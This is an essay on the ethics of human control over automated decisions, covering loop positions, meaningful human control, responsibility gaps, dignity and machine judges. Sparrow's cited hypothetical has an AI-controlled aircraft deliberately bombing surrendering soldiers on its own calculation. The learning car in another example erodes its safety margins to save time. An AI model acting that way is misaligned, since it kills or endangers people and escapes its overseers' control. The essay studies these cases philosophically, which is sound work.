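# Human control over automated decisions and why it matters morally

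## What it means for a person to control an automated decision

An automated decision is a choice that affects the world and that a machine makes without a person deciding that particular case. For example, a thermostat switches on a boiler, a bank's software rejects a loan application, or a car brakes for a child. Few people mind about the thermostat, but many feel that somebody ought to be in charge of decisions like the other two. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about what being in charge means.

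Control is hard to define partly because complaints about lacking it vary so much from case to case. For example, when a video ends in a short-video phone app, software picks the next one, typically by predicting what will keep the user watching. No employee reviews the choice. The user can close the app whenever she likes, but she often stays half an hour longer than she meant to.

Another example is a partly automated car, which steers itself while its driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, mentions a 2016 crash in which a driver died because his car, in its automated mode, mistook a large white truck for part of the sky.

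Some weapons, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some of this technology is old. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, cites ship-mounted anti-missile systems, which already attack automatically when their sensors detect certain indicators.

People say of all these machines that "the human is out of control", and they can mean any of three things.

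People who complain that an automated decision is outside human control may mean that nobody decides the particular act. Nobody decides which video a recommender system plays next, which target an autonomous weapon strikes, or each small turn of a self-driving car's steering wheel. On its own this is a weak complaint, because nobody decides each time a thermostat turns on the heat either.

People who say that nobody controls an automated decision may mean that nobody could stop the resulting act. This isn't true of an automated video feed, because the user can put the phone down, but it may well be true of an autonomous weapon. A self-driving car is harder to classify, because the driver has a brake pedal but may not have the time or attention to use it.

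They may instead mean that the machine steers the person. This applies most to the feed and hardly at all to the weapon. The user makes every swipe herself, but her conduct has started to follow the aims the app was designed to serve instead of her own.

A remedy for one of these complaints may do nothing for another. A stop button would help with the weapon, but it wouldn't help the user who can't leave her feed, because she already has a way to turn it off.

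### In, on and over the loop

Engineers usually describe human control by where a person stands in relation to a "loop". She is in the loop if she approves each action, on the loop if she watches and can intervene, and over the loop if she sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews the results afterwards. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval turns into rubber-stamping when cases arrive quickly, people who watch become less vigilant over time, and reviewing results afterwards catches harm to individuals late. It recommends combining the positions according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for large sums or vulnerable people.

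The spatial picture of a person "in" or "on" the loop is imprecise, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace it with a causal test. A person is in the loop, as a "gate", if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop, as a "switch", if the process produces its decision by default and she can prevent, change or override it. If a hiring program's ranking takes effect unless a manager steps in, the manager is on the loop, whatever her job title. If nothing happens until she signs, she is in the loop, even if she takes little interest in the decision.

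A person who watches carefully and never intervenes makes no causal difference to the decisions that go through. Baum and Laux still give her credit, since she would have vetoed a defective decision, and much of good oversight consists of this kind of watching.

They do not treat "over the loop" as a separate category. They count later review, and limits that someone sets in advance, as further ways of being "on the loop". But they distinguish a person who can step in before a decision takes effect, and so change it, from someone who reads the logs afterwards and can change only what the system does in future. This distinction matters for judging cases. They count setting limits in advance as control only if people can revisit those limits after seeing how the system behaves; otherwise, it is just design.

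The same driver can occupy all of these positions in one car. In Baum and Laux's example, the car asks her to confirm each lane change, so she is in the loop for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic unless she overrides it, so she is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, but if she can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, she has some control over it from above. So we have to specify which decision we mean before we can say whether a human is in the loop.

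*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the metaphor of a "human in the loop" to diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which signals run from sensors to a controller and instructions run back to motors. An engineer can put a person into that loop. Software that decides on a loan has no such loop, because information comes in from many places and the decision does not routinely go back to them. In everyday speech, "keep me in the loop" means only "keep me informed". A vendor who advertises a "human in the loop" can therefore suggest control where a person only receives information. Wilson and colleagues call this sort of thing humanwashing, after greenwashing.

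The phrase "human in the loop" also refers to different duties in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how the human in the loop prevents unintended harm in aviation, authorises consequential actions in weapons systems, and supplies feedback that developers use for training in machine learning. With software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, the same user has all these roles and may think she is rating an answer when she is authorising a payment.

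The words are still useful, but they describe a position, and a person can hold that position while controlling very little.

### Levels of automation

An older scheme ranks automation on ten levels, from human control at the bottom to computer autonomy at the top. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, where the practical problem was how much work to give an onboard computer. In the wording that later researchers use, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Nearer the top, it informs the human only if asked.

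Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 differs in kind from the other eight, because the person goes from approving actions to vetoing them. The car example shows why they are right. Suppose the driver is looking at her phone when the car proposes a lane change, and she doesn't respond. At level 5 the car stays in its lane because she hasn't approved the change, but at level 6 it changes lanes because she hasn't objected.

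In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) raises a different objection. The scale has only one dimension, so anyone who uses it will assume that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and proposes that designers aim for high levels of both. With an automatic gearbox, for example, the driver no longer chooses gears but keeps almost all her control over where the car goes and how fast. Shneiderman's framework allows that the same could hold for a car that also steers, but whether it does depends on the car and its driver.

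### Two kinds of autonomy

The autonomy on that scale is system autonomy, a machine's ability to act without step-by-step human instruction. A 2023 British government white paper, which Wilson and colleagues quote, describes it as the ability to "make decisions without the express intent or ongoing control of a human". This kind of autonomy doesn't imply free will or moral standing, and a ship's gun can have a high degree of it.

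Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to run her life by reasons and values she accepts as her own. A machine can gain system autonomy without reducing anyone's personal autonomy, although the shared word may suggest otherwise. A car that needed no driver would have a great deal of system autonomy, and it might give someone who cannot drive more say over her own life than she has ever had. The video feed has much less system autonomy, since it only chooses the next item from a list, but it threatens the user's capacity to spend an evening as she thinks best.

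A person can lose control of what she herself does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which requires an agent to act from a process that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control. Manipulation, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging can all undermine ownership of the process, so that the victim's behaviour reflects someone else's reasons rather than her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were not writing about phones, and a video feed is much milder than brainwashing. Whether it undermines a user's control in a similar way depends on facts about her, such as whether she would stop if she had a good reason to, and whether on reflection she minds losing half an hour to it.

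### Causing an outcome and controlling it

The same theory explains why a person can cause an outcome without controlling it. For example, a woman with severe agoraphobia sees from her window that someone in the street needs help. She knows she ought to go out, but she stays in. Her own mind causes her to stay, but the reasons she recognises do not change what she does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this as causal control without rational control.

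Machines can put healthy people in a similar position. Imagine an operator who must press a button before a weapon fires, and who presses it by reflex whenever a light comes on. She is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since the weapon can't fire without her. But she would press the button even if there were children at the target, because nothing at her desk shows whether children are there. For her to control the weapon by reasons, the presence of children would have to affect whether it fires. Philosophers call this relation between reasons and behaviour tracking.

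Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list several ways a person can be present, and even causally contribute to the outcome, without having the kind of control that matters morally. All of them can apply to the driver of the partly automated car. She can influence the wrong part of the process, because she can brake but can't change how the software classifies a white truck. She can lack information, such as the fact that a bright sky confuses the cameras. After an uneventful hour, she may also lack the psychological capacity to react in the second she has.

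Someone far from an act in space and time may still control it quite well. Defenders of automated ship-mounted guns say the crew understand what sets off the sensors and decide where and for how long the gun runs, so it fires only at the sort of target they would want it to. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, that could in principle be enough for control, provided someone understands the system and accepts that others will hold her to account for it.

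### The phrase "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a 2013 paper by the campaign group Article 36. The British government had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a doctrine note from its own defence ministry held that an unmanned aircraft firing on its sensors alone could be entirely legal. Article 36 argued that the government had to specify what its promise meant. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which required adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Setting a mission's parameters beforehand would not be enough. A later briefing by Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" had to involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs her to. Liu and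 Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then applied it to self-driving cars, arguing that transport accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. Liu and Xu apply it to medical diagnosis and to AI software generally. The idea became less strict as it spread, since Article 36 wanted a person to start every attack, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow control at a distance. Liu and Xu report that no definition has won universal acceptance, but the versions share the idea that control lets people steer a system by their reasons and fairly answer for what it does.

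### The questions to ask, in order

Anyone judging a particular case needs to settle four things. The order matters, mostly because people are tempted to start in the middle, by finding out what the available staff can manage, and then declare that to be the control the case requires.

1. Does control matter here, and why? For the thermostat it hardly does. Where it does, the reason shapes everything that follows. If the objection to a video feed is that it steers the user, hiring an employee to approve each video would miss the point.

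2. What control does that reason require? The answer has to name the decision, the person, and whether she should be in, on or over the loop. More is not always better. A car that waited for its driver's approval before an emergency stop would be a worse car.

3. Can the people involved exercise it? This is a question of fact, about time, information, authority and attention. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

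4. What follows if they cannot? Sometimes the answer is a better interface or better training. Sometimes it is a change to the surroundings: Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car which cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians might remain under control if it had lanes of its own. Control may also have to move to someone earlier in the chain, such as the designer or the official who sets the limits. If none of that supplies the control the case requires, there is a strong reason not to leave the decision to the machine.

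## Who is responsible when no person made the decision

One common reason for wanting a person in control is that somebody should answer for any harm. We can blame a careless driver who injures a cyclist, but if a machine made the decision that caused the injury, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Some philosophers think this is reason enough not to let machines make certain decisions.

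In a hypothetical case, a partly automated car keeps learning after its sale from the driving records of every car of the same model. Over some months, the software learns to pass cyclists more closely, because close passes save time and none has yet ended in a collision. Then a car of this model clips a cyclist and breaks her hip. Its driver was watching the road, as the manual required, but had only half a second to react. The manufacturer tested the car before sale, when it still left cyclists plenty of room.

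### The argument from control and foresight

The phrase "responsibility gap" for cases like this comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by specifying in a manual what the machine will do in normal use. Someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

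A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. With traditional software, a programmer writes every instruction and can find and fix any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights, which nobody can read directly, so engineers can only run test cases and check the outputs. Some systems also keep learning in use, by trial and error, so the test results go out of date. Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic in the building. They have to make mistakes to improve, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

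Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. For some of the harms that learning machines cause, neither the makers nor the operators had that control or foresight.
3. It is not fair, or makes no sense, to blame the machine.
4. Some of these harms still call for somebody to take the blame.

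If all four are true, some harms call for blame that nobody can fairly bear, and each of them is a responsibility gap.

Matthias spends most of his paper on premise 2. He takes premise 1 from Fischer and Ravizza's work on control and does not argue for premise 3. There is no gap without premise 4, as one of his own cases shows. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, yet nothing seems to be missing. Matthias thinks that with learning machines our usual ways of assigning responsibility will offend our sense of justice more and more often, but he says little about why those harms differ from the loss on Mars. His robot pet is a better candidate for a gap. It discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small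 child and injures him.

He does not recommend giving such machines up, which he considers unrealistic. He wants moral practice and the law to change instead.

### The surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots* (not the Article 36 paper of the same name), argues for the premises that Matthias stated without defending and reaches a harsher conclusion. He imagines a military aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It bombed them for a reason, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

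It is hard to deny that someone should answer for the deaths in this case. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the people killed in it. He argues that killing without meeting that condition treats the enemy like vermin and leaves relatives with no answer about who killed their family members and why. He accepts that there may be no one to hold responsible for an occasional accident, but he objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find anyone responsible.

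He then considers who might be responsible. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

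The commanding officer knowingly took a risk, like an officer who orders long-range artillery fire. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. We could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Destroying the aircraft would count as punishment only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and we would have to mourn its loss as we mourn a soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it to war in place of soldiers.

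Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Commanders do not fully control child soldiers, who make their own decisions, but the children do not understand enough to be responsible for what they do. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, machines will also act without full human control and be unable to bear responsibility. Blaming the commander anyway would be unfair to her, and blaming nobody would be unfair to the dead, so he concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

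Having a person approve each strike may not solve the problem either. Sparrow describes fighter pilots whose computers sort radar signals into friend and foe and show them as icons on a screen. The pilot makes the final decision, but she relies on the computer's earlier decision about who is a foe.

Sparrow's argument is weakest where it excuses the commander. It depends on a difference between a weapon that is unpredictable and a weapon that chooses, and Sparrow concedes that the sense in which such a weapon could attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious". If the weapon is only unpredictable, then by his own reasoning the commander is responsible for what it does, as she is for stray shells. The car that hit the cyclist is more like artillery than like a weapon that chooses. Nobody thinks it wanted to hurt her, so its maker and driver can excuse themselves only on Matthias's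 grounds.

### Gaps in other kinds of responsibility

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that "responsibility" has several senses and that machines can create a gap in each sense.

Matthias described a culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. An example is a road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. Many people contribute to how an automated car behaves, including the driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers, the drivers whose data trained the system, and the agency that set the standards.

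A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for the diagnosis, even if it is correct and nobody is at fault.

Officials also owe the public explanations, and a public accountability gap arises when they cannot give them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the software that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. Much of the discretion in such decisions has passed from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees.

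The last kind, the active responsibility gap, concerns duties to prevent future harm. People may not know they have these duties, or they may lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. For example, the manager of a technology company may sincerely believe that her products make life more comfortable and that their effects on privacy or well-being are not her responsibility.

The distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap can leave another open. Suppose engineers can work out, after weeks of effort, why the car passed the cyclist so closely. She then gets her explanation, but that doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the car's behavior. Gaps can also arise without machine learning. Large bureaucracies produced harms without culprits long before anyone automated them, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

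### Control through the machine

Many critics reject premise 2, that makers and operators lack control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a robot's behaviour as something people do through the robot, and they argue that people can keep control of it even when the robot is highly autonomous. According to van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, Ezio Di Nucci has argued that people use autonomous technologies precisely to gain control. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that the military chain of command lets us work out who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

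These critics can also appeal to indirect control. Someone who is very drunk may have no direct control over what he does, but he is still to blame for it, because he could have stayed sober. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say it can be legitimate to blame the manager of a car company for what happens if she puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

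On this view the cyclist can blame the manufacturer, which let its cars learn from one another without fixing a minimum distance from cyclists. Though its engineers could not have foreseen this collision, they could have predicted that software which learns to save time would start to reduce its safety margins.

Matthias replies that we cannot tell from a statistic about how often lifts go wrong who is responsible for a particular failure. He also separates blame for selling a machine without proper warnings from blame for what it later does. This is only partly convincing, because we blame drunk drivers for injuring people, not just for drinking, even though they could not have known whom they would hit.

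Suppose instead that the manufacturer did fix a minimum distance, tested every update and warned its drivers, and the software then misjudged the distance because of a fault that no competent engineer would have expected. Premise 2 is then true, and we can no longer appeal to indirect control to hold anyone responsible. Manufacturers are seldom this careful, so the appeal does show that responsibility gaps are much rarer than Matthias suggests. But it doesn't show that there are none, or explain what anyone owes the cyclist in a case like this.

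### Responsibility without control

Perhaps premise 1 is wrong and even the careful manufacturer is responsible, because responsibility does not always require control. People sometimes accept responsibility for things they do not control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for what autonomous robots do, in effect writing a "blank check". *Responsibility Before Freedom* proposes a similar arrangement for ordinary users, who would lend the machine their right to act and let it act on their behalf.

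The law can also impose responsibility. Under strict liability, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, a fairly simple causal connection to the harm is enough. The cyclist would not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer would pay for her treatment and lost earnings.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a dynamic, flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology.

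Paying for a harm is different from being at fault for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that deciding who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next accident. A rich company can treat compensation as a cost of doing business, and liability does nothing about risky conduct that has not yet provably harmed anyone. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a state that holds people legally responsible when they lacked the relevant kind of control may treat them unfairly and find its rules hard to enforce in court.

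Volunteering makes this less unfair, since an officer who signs a blank check knows what she is agreeing to. But blaming her means judging that she acted badly, and signing doesn't make that true. So premise 1 is false of liability, and probably false of the duty to face the victim and explain, but it still looks true of blame. The cyclist gets her money and perhaps an apology, but if the manufacturer took every reasonable care, we still can't explain why she should feel that someone wronged her.

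### Gaps worth accepting

Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that we should always worry about them. They can grant all four premises, but they reject Sparrow's inference from the existence of a gap to the conclusion that we should not use the machine.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. They disagree partly about what "gap" means. If a gap is by definition a case where someone ought to be responsible and nobody is, then Champagne is right that we can't be indifferent to it. But we can regret a gap and still accept it for the sake of something else, such as fewer road deaths.

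Simpson and Müller defend a trade of this kind. We tolerate the occasional bridge collapse that is nobody's fault, if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They think we can accept intelligent machines on similar terms, provided that the risk to each person is as low as technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide what is feasible, and that engineers may honestly conclude that nobody was to blame when a well-informed outsider would disagree. They point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence, for much the same reason.

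Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, because a machine can relieve people of tragic choices, in which a person does something terrible whichever option she takes. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice. If a machine allocated the ventilator, she would not have to live with having picked who died.

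When a machine allocates ventilators, the obvious person to hold responsible is whoever wrote the rule it follows. That person still made the choice, though it may be easier to bear when made in advance and without meeting the patients, and the family of a patient who dies will still want to know the reasons. Gaps in responsibility also harm everyone else because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue, people who can count on escaping blame have less incentive to take care.

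This defence of gaps relies on tragic choices, but nobody faced one in the cyclist's case, because the car had room to pass her safely. The defence therefore gives her no reason to be content that there is nobody to blame. If a child had run into the road and the car had to hit either the child or the cyclist, the driver might well have been glad not to make the decision.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reject premise 4. By their definition, a responsibility gap exists only if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting but no human is blameworthy. They argue that this never happens. Sometimes a person is indirectly to blame, like the drunk, and philosophers have been too quick to excuse her. In the other cases, blame is not fitting because what happened was an accident. On this view, if the careful manufacturer took every reasonable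 precaution, the cyclist had an accident and there is no responsibility gap.

They think the real problem is what they call a control gap, a discrepancy between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it ought to have or imitate. In the original version of the case, the car's software controlled how close it came to cyclists, but nothing in the system gave their safety the weight a decent driver gives it. This gap put every cyclist on the road at risk for weeks before the collision. It would have been just as objectionable if nobody had been hurt.

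Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that there is a duty to close control gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable. The methods they suggest include meaningful human control, safety engineering (such as a fixed minimum distance from cyclists), and social control. In principle, a machine that became a moral agent would also close the gap.

This is the most helpful of the replies for anyone who has to judge a system before people use it, because it doesn't require waiting until someone is harmed and then looking for someone to blame. But someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable, which raises again the disagreement with Simpson and Müller over who should set that level.

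It also has less to offer people who have already been hurt. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers their side and gives an important role to reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If the collision was an accident, the cyclist's resentment has no proper target, and she should come to see her broken hip as she would if a falling branch had caused it. She may find that hard because, unlike the branch, the car was something people designed, sold and profited from. The control-gap view does not explain why their involvement should seem to matter even when all of them were careful.

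There are also cases where someone is to blame but nobody can find out who. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not count these as responsibility gaps, since the only obstacle is our lack of knowledge. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) puts them in a separate category, epistemic responsibility gaps. To the cyclist, such a case may look the same as an accident. She will never learn whether the manufacturer was careless if it kept no record of what each update changed.

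Shifting attention from blame to control does not eliminate blame, because somebody must have the duty to close control gaps. Once a particular engineer or manager has the job of checking how closely the cars pass cyclists, and the time and authority to do it, it is fair to blame her if she doesn't.

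## Whether human control matters for other reasons

Even if we could always find somebody to hold responsible for what a machine did, many people would not want a machine to decide whether they go to prison. Some of their reasons depend on how well the machine performs, while others would apply to a machine that never made a mistake.

### Distinctions that machines miss

A person may notice something morally important that the machine has missed. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic gives the example of a drone whose software mistakes a man carrying a carpet for a combatant with a rocket launcher. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and broke protocol by not treating it as an attack.

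Some distinctions require more than accurate perception. For example, the laws of war forbid attacks that would harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage, and no sensor can measure whether harm is excessive.

Safety may not always be a reason for human control. If software becomes better than people at telling carpets from rocket launchers, safety will be a reason to leave the decision to the software. Davidovic accepts this. She says that when the purpose is safety, where to put the person should depend only on evidence about what works.

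A test covers only the distinctions its designers thought to include. Engineers can't count how often an automated car mistakes a white truck for the sky until they think of that error. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini would impose the stricter levels of human control on weapons by default, because we are uncertain how the weapons will behave. That default is sensible for a new machine, but less so for one with a long record in surroundings that don't change.

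### The dignity argument

According to the dignity argument, letting a machine decide a person's fate can wrong her even if the decision is correct. Human Rights Watch applied this argument to weapons in 2016, saying that a machine can't comprehend the value of a life, so allowing it to decide who dies deprives people of their dignity. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* gives a milder, civilian version, in which a job seeker whom a hiring program has mischaracterised wants someone to give her "dignified consideration".

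We owe people more than accurate decisions. A court that convicted a guilty man by tossing a coin would still have wronged him. But a good machine's decision, unlike a coin toss, is based on the evidence, so those who argue that human control matters for reasons other than accuracy have to explain what else the machine's decision lacks.

Critics think autonomous weapons need not violate human dignity. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes that the use of a weapon shows basic respect for dignity if and only if the weapon acts as a responsible combatant would, which includes minimizing incidental harm to non-combatants. The article leaves open whether any autonomous weapon can meet that standard. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus points out that people decide beforehand to attack enemy combatants, and the machine only determines which ones to attack and when.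 A soldier usually shoots an enemy combatant simply because he is one. If a machine attacks him for the same reason, it is hard to see why his dignity suffers more.

One reply is that respect depends on who is acting as well as on what they do. A soldier can understand what it means to kill someone, even if he seldom thinks about it in battle, and he can hold his fire. Leveringhaus himself stresses this ability to hold fire, because nobody can reconsider once an autonomous weapon has picked its target. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also connects meaningful human control with the importance of choice, and treats agency as part of dignity.

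This reply is more convincing for killing than for job applications. A recruiter who skims a CV for ten seconds could consider the applicant properly, but that doesn't help the applicant unless the recruiter does it. Outside war, the dignity argument seems to be about whether people are actually considered, and a manager who approves a program's rankings without reading them hasn't considered anyone.

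### A judge who could be the defendant

A defendant might also object that a machine judge could never be in her position. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy those who judge should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgment. A juror knows that she could be put on trial one day, which makes the verdict an act of self-rule. A machine has no liberty to lose, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They don't claim that jury trials began because jurors could themselves be tried, but they think this vulnerability explains some of the core features of jury trials and is among the best reasons for keeping them.

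Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call this reason deontic, meaning it concerns what we owe people rather than what produces the best results. They hold that it would apply even if machines were demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility, the idea that judges should be people who could themselves be defendants, is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. Presumably we want such judges because they have reason to be careful and fair. If we could make AI judges careful and fair in some other way, role-reversibility might be necessary only for human judges.

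Human control may be the only way to secure mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A programmer could write software that shortens one prison sentence in twenty, but that looks more like a milder sentencing policy than like mercy. However, a human judge may find it easier to imagine herself in the place of a defendant who resembles her, so she may show mercy unequally.

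The argument is also narrow. It applies to criminal verdicts and sentences, where citizens condemn a fellow citizen, but has little bearing on when an automated car should brake.

### Power that people can challenge

When a public body refuses someone parole or a benefit, they should be able to ask why and dispute the answer. Davidovic treats this as separate from accuracy. Even if a program predicted reoffending accurately, with equally few false alarms for every racial group, prisoners would still need to know enough about it to challenge its results in their own cases.

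This looks like an argument for openness rather than for human control, because people can be opaque too. A parole board member who goes by instinct may be unable to explain her decision, whereas anyone can check a short published formula.

But a person has to hear the challenge. If a prisoner appeals and the board just runs the same software on the same data, he hasn't had a hearing. He needs someone with the authority to change the decision and, if the fault is general, to change the formula. The need for a hearing is therefore a good reason for human control over appeals and over the rules, but a much weaker reason for having an official approve every initial decision.

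### Control for its own sake

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that some forms of control may be good in themselves. His main example is self-control, which many philosophers have counted as part of virtue. We also admire gymnasts and violinists partly for their mastery itself. Nyholm suggests that when someone uses a machine to pursue her own goals, we can see the machine as an extension of her agency and her control over it as a form of self-control. On this view, losing control of the machine would be a little like getting drunk and then losing control of a car.

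The driver of a partly automated car may well have this kind of control if she chooses the destination, understands what the car is doing and can overrule it. The user of a video feed doesn't, because the designers chose the software's goals.

Still, more control isn't always better. Nyholm borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in which a passenger on a motorway tells a self-driving car to stop, and the car stops immediately, causing a crash.

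Nyholm also thinks control over other people is typically bad in itself. He doubts robots will ever be persons, but he thinks wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person would symbolise something ugly. Not controlling it might be unsafe, so he recommends not building such robots without a strong reason. One possible reason is therapy. The robot Kaspar is used in experimental treatment of children with autism. The symbolism may not be as bad as he fears, because parents, teachers and employers all have considerable control over other people, within limits, and we criticise them if they neglect to use it.

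Self-control is valuable mainly to the person who has it. A bank that closely controls its lending software may display what Nyholm calls organisational self-control, but that doesn't help an applicant whom it wrongly turns down. Nyholm could reply that a virtue is admirable whoever benefits from it. That may be true, but the applicant shouldn't have to lose a loan so that the bank can exercise self-control.

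### Eggert's critique

People who call for meaningful human control over weapons often appeal to several reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for example, say the human operator should prevent indiscriminate attacks, make it possible to hold someone legally responsible, and ensure that only moral agents decide about people's lives, bodies and property. The philosopher Linda Eggert asks whether human control secures dignity, responsibility and compliance with the rules. She takes meaningful control to mean direct control in real time, after someone has activated the weapon. She thinks it achieves much less than its supporters assume, though she doesn't want to abandon the idea.

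Human control is supposed to make weapons comply with the laws of war. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* notes that those laws don't explicitly require human control, only that weapons and methods of warfare comply. Eggert doubts that legal compliance is enough, because the law permits some killing that is morally wrong, such as the "collateral" killing of civilians by an army with no just cause. An operator could therefore keep a weapon within the law and still oversee wrongful deaths. Perhaps weapons should follow stricter principles, closer to human rights law, but then we need to work out those principles before we can say what the operator is there to ensure.

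According to Wilson and colleagues, the problems Eggert describes also arise in healthcare, finance and vehicles. A partly automated car might obey every traffic law and still pass a wobbling child on a bicycle faster than a considerate driver would. A driver who only checks that the car is acting legally won't slow it down.

Eggert takes seriously the idea that delegating killing to a machine violates dignity, but she doubts that human control would fix this. People can be extremely cruel, and a sadist may enjoy taking a life precisely because he understands its value. Machines lack mercy, but they also lack vengefulness and panic. Eggert suggests that defenders of control may really care about guilt and regret. Perhaps someone can fittingly regret a death only if she was in control of it, and her regret shows some respect for the victim. Even so, we would have to weigh that respect against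 the lives that a more precise weapon might save, and saving those lives also respects people's dignity.

On responsibility, Eggert distinguishes blaming someone from making someone pay. A lack of human control matters for punishment but need not prevent compensation, since states pay reparations even for injustices whose perpetrators are dead. She also thinks control matters in another way, because if someone could and should have stopped the weapon, we can hold that person responsible for wrongfully failing to prevent the death.

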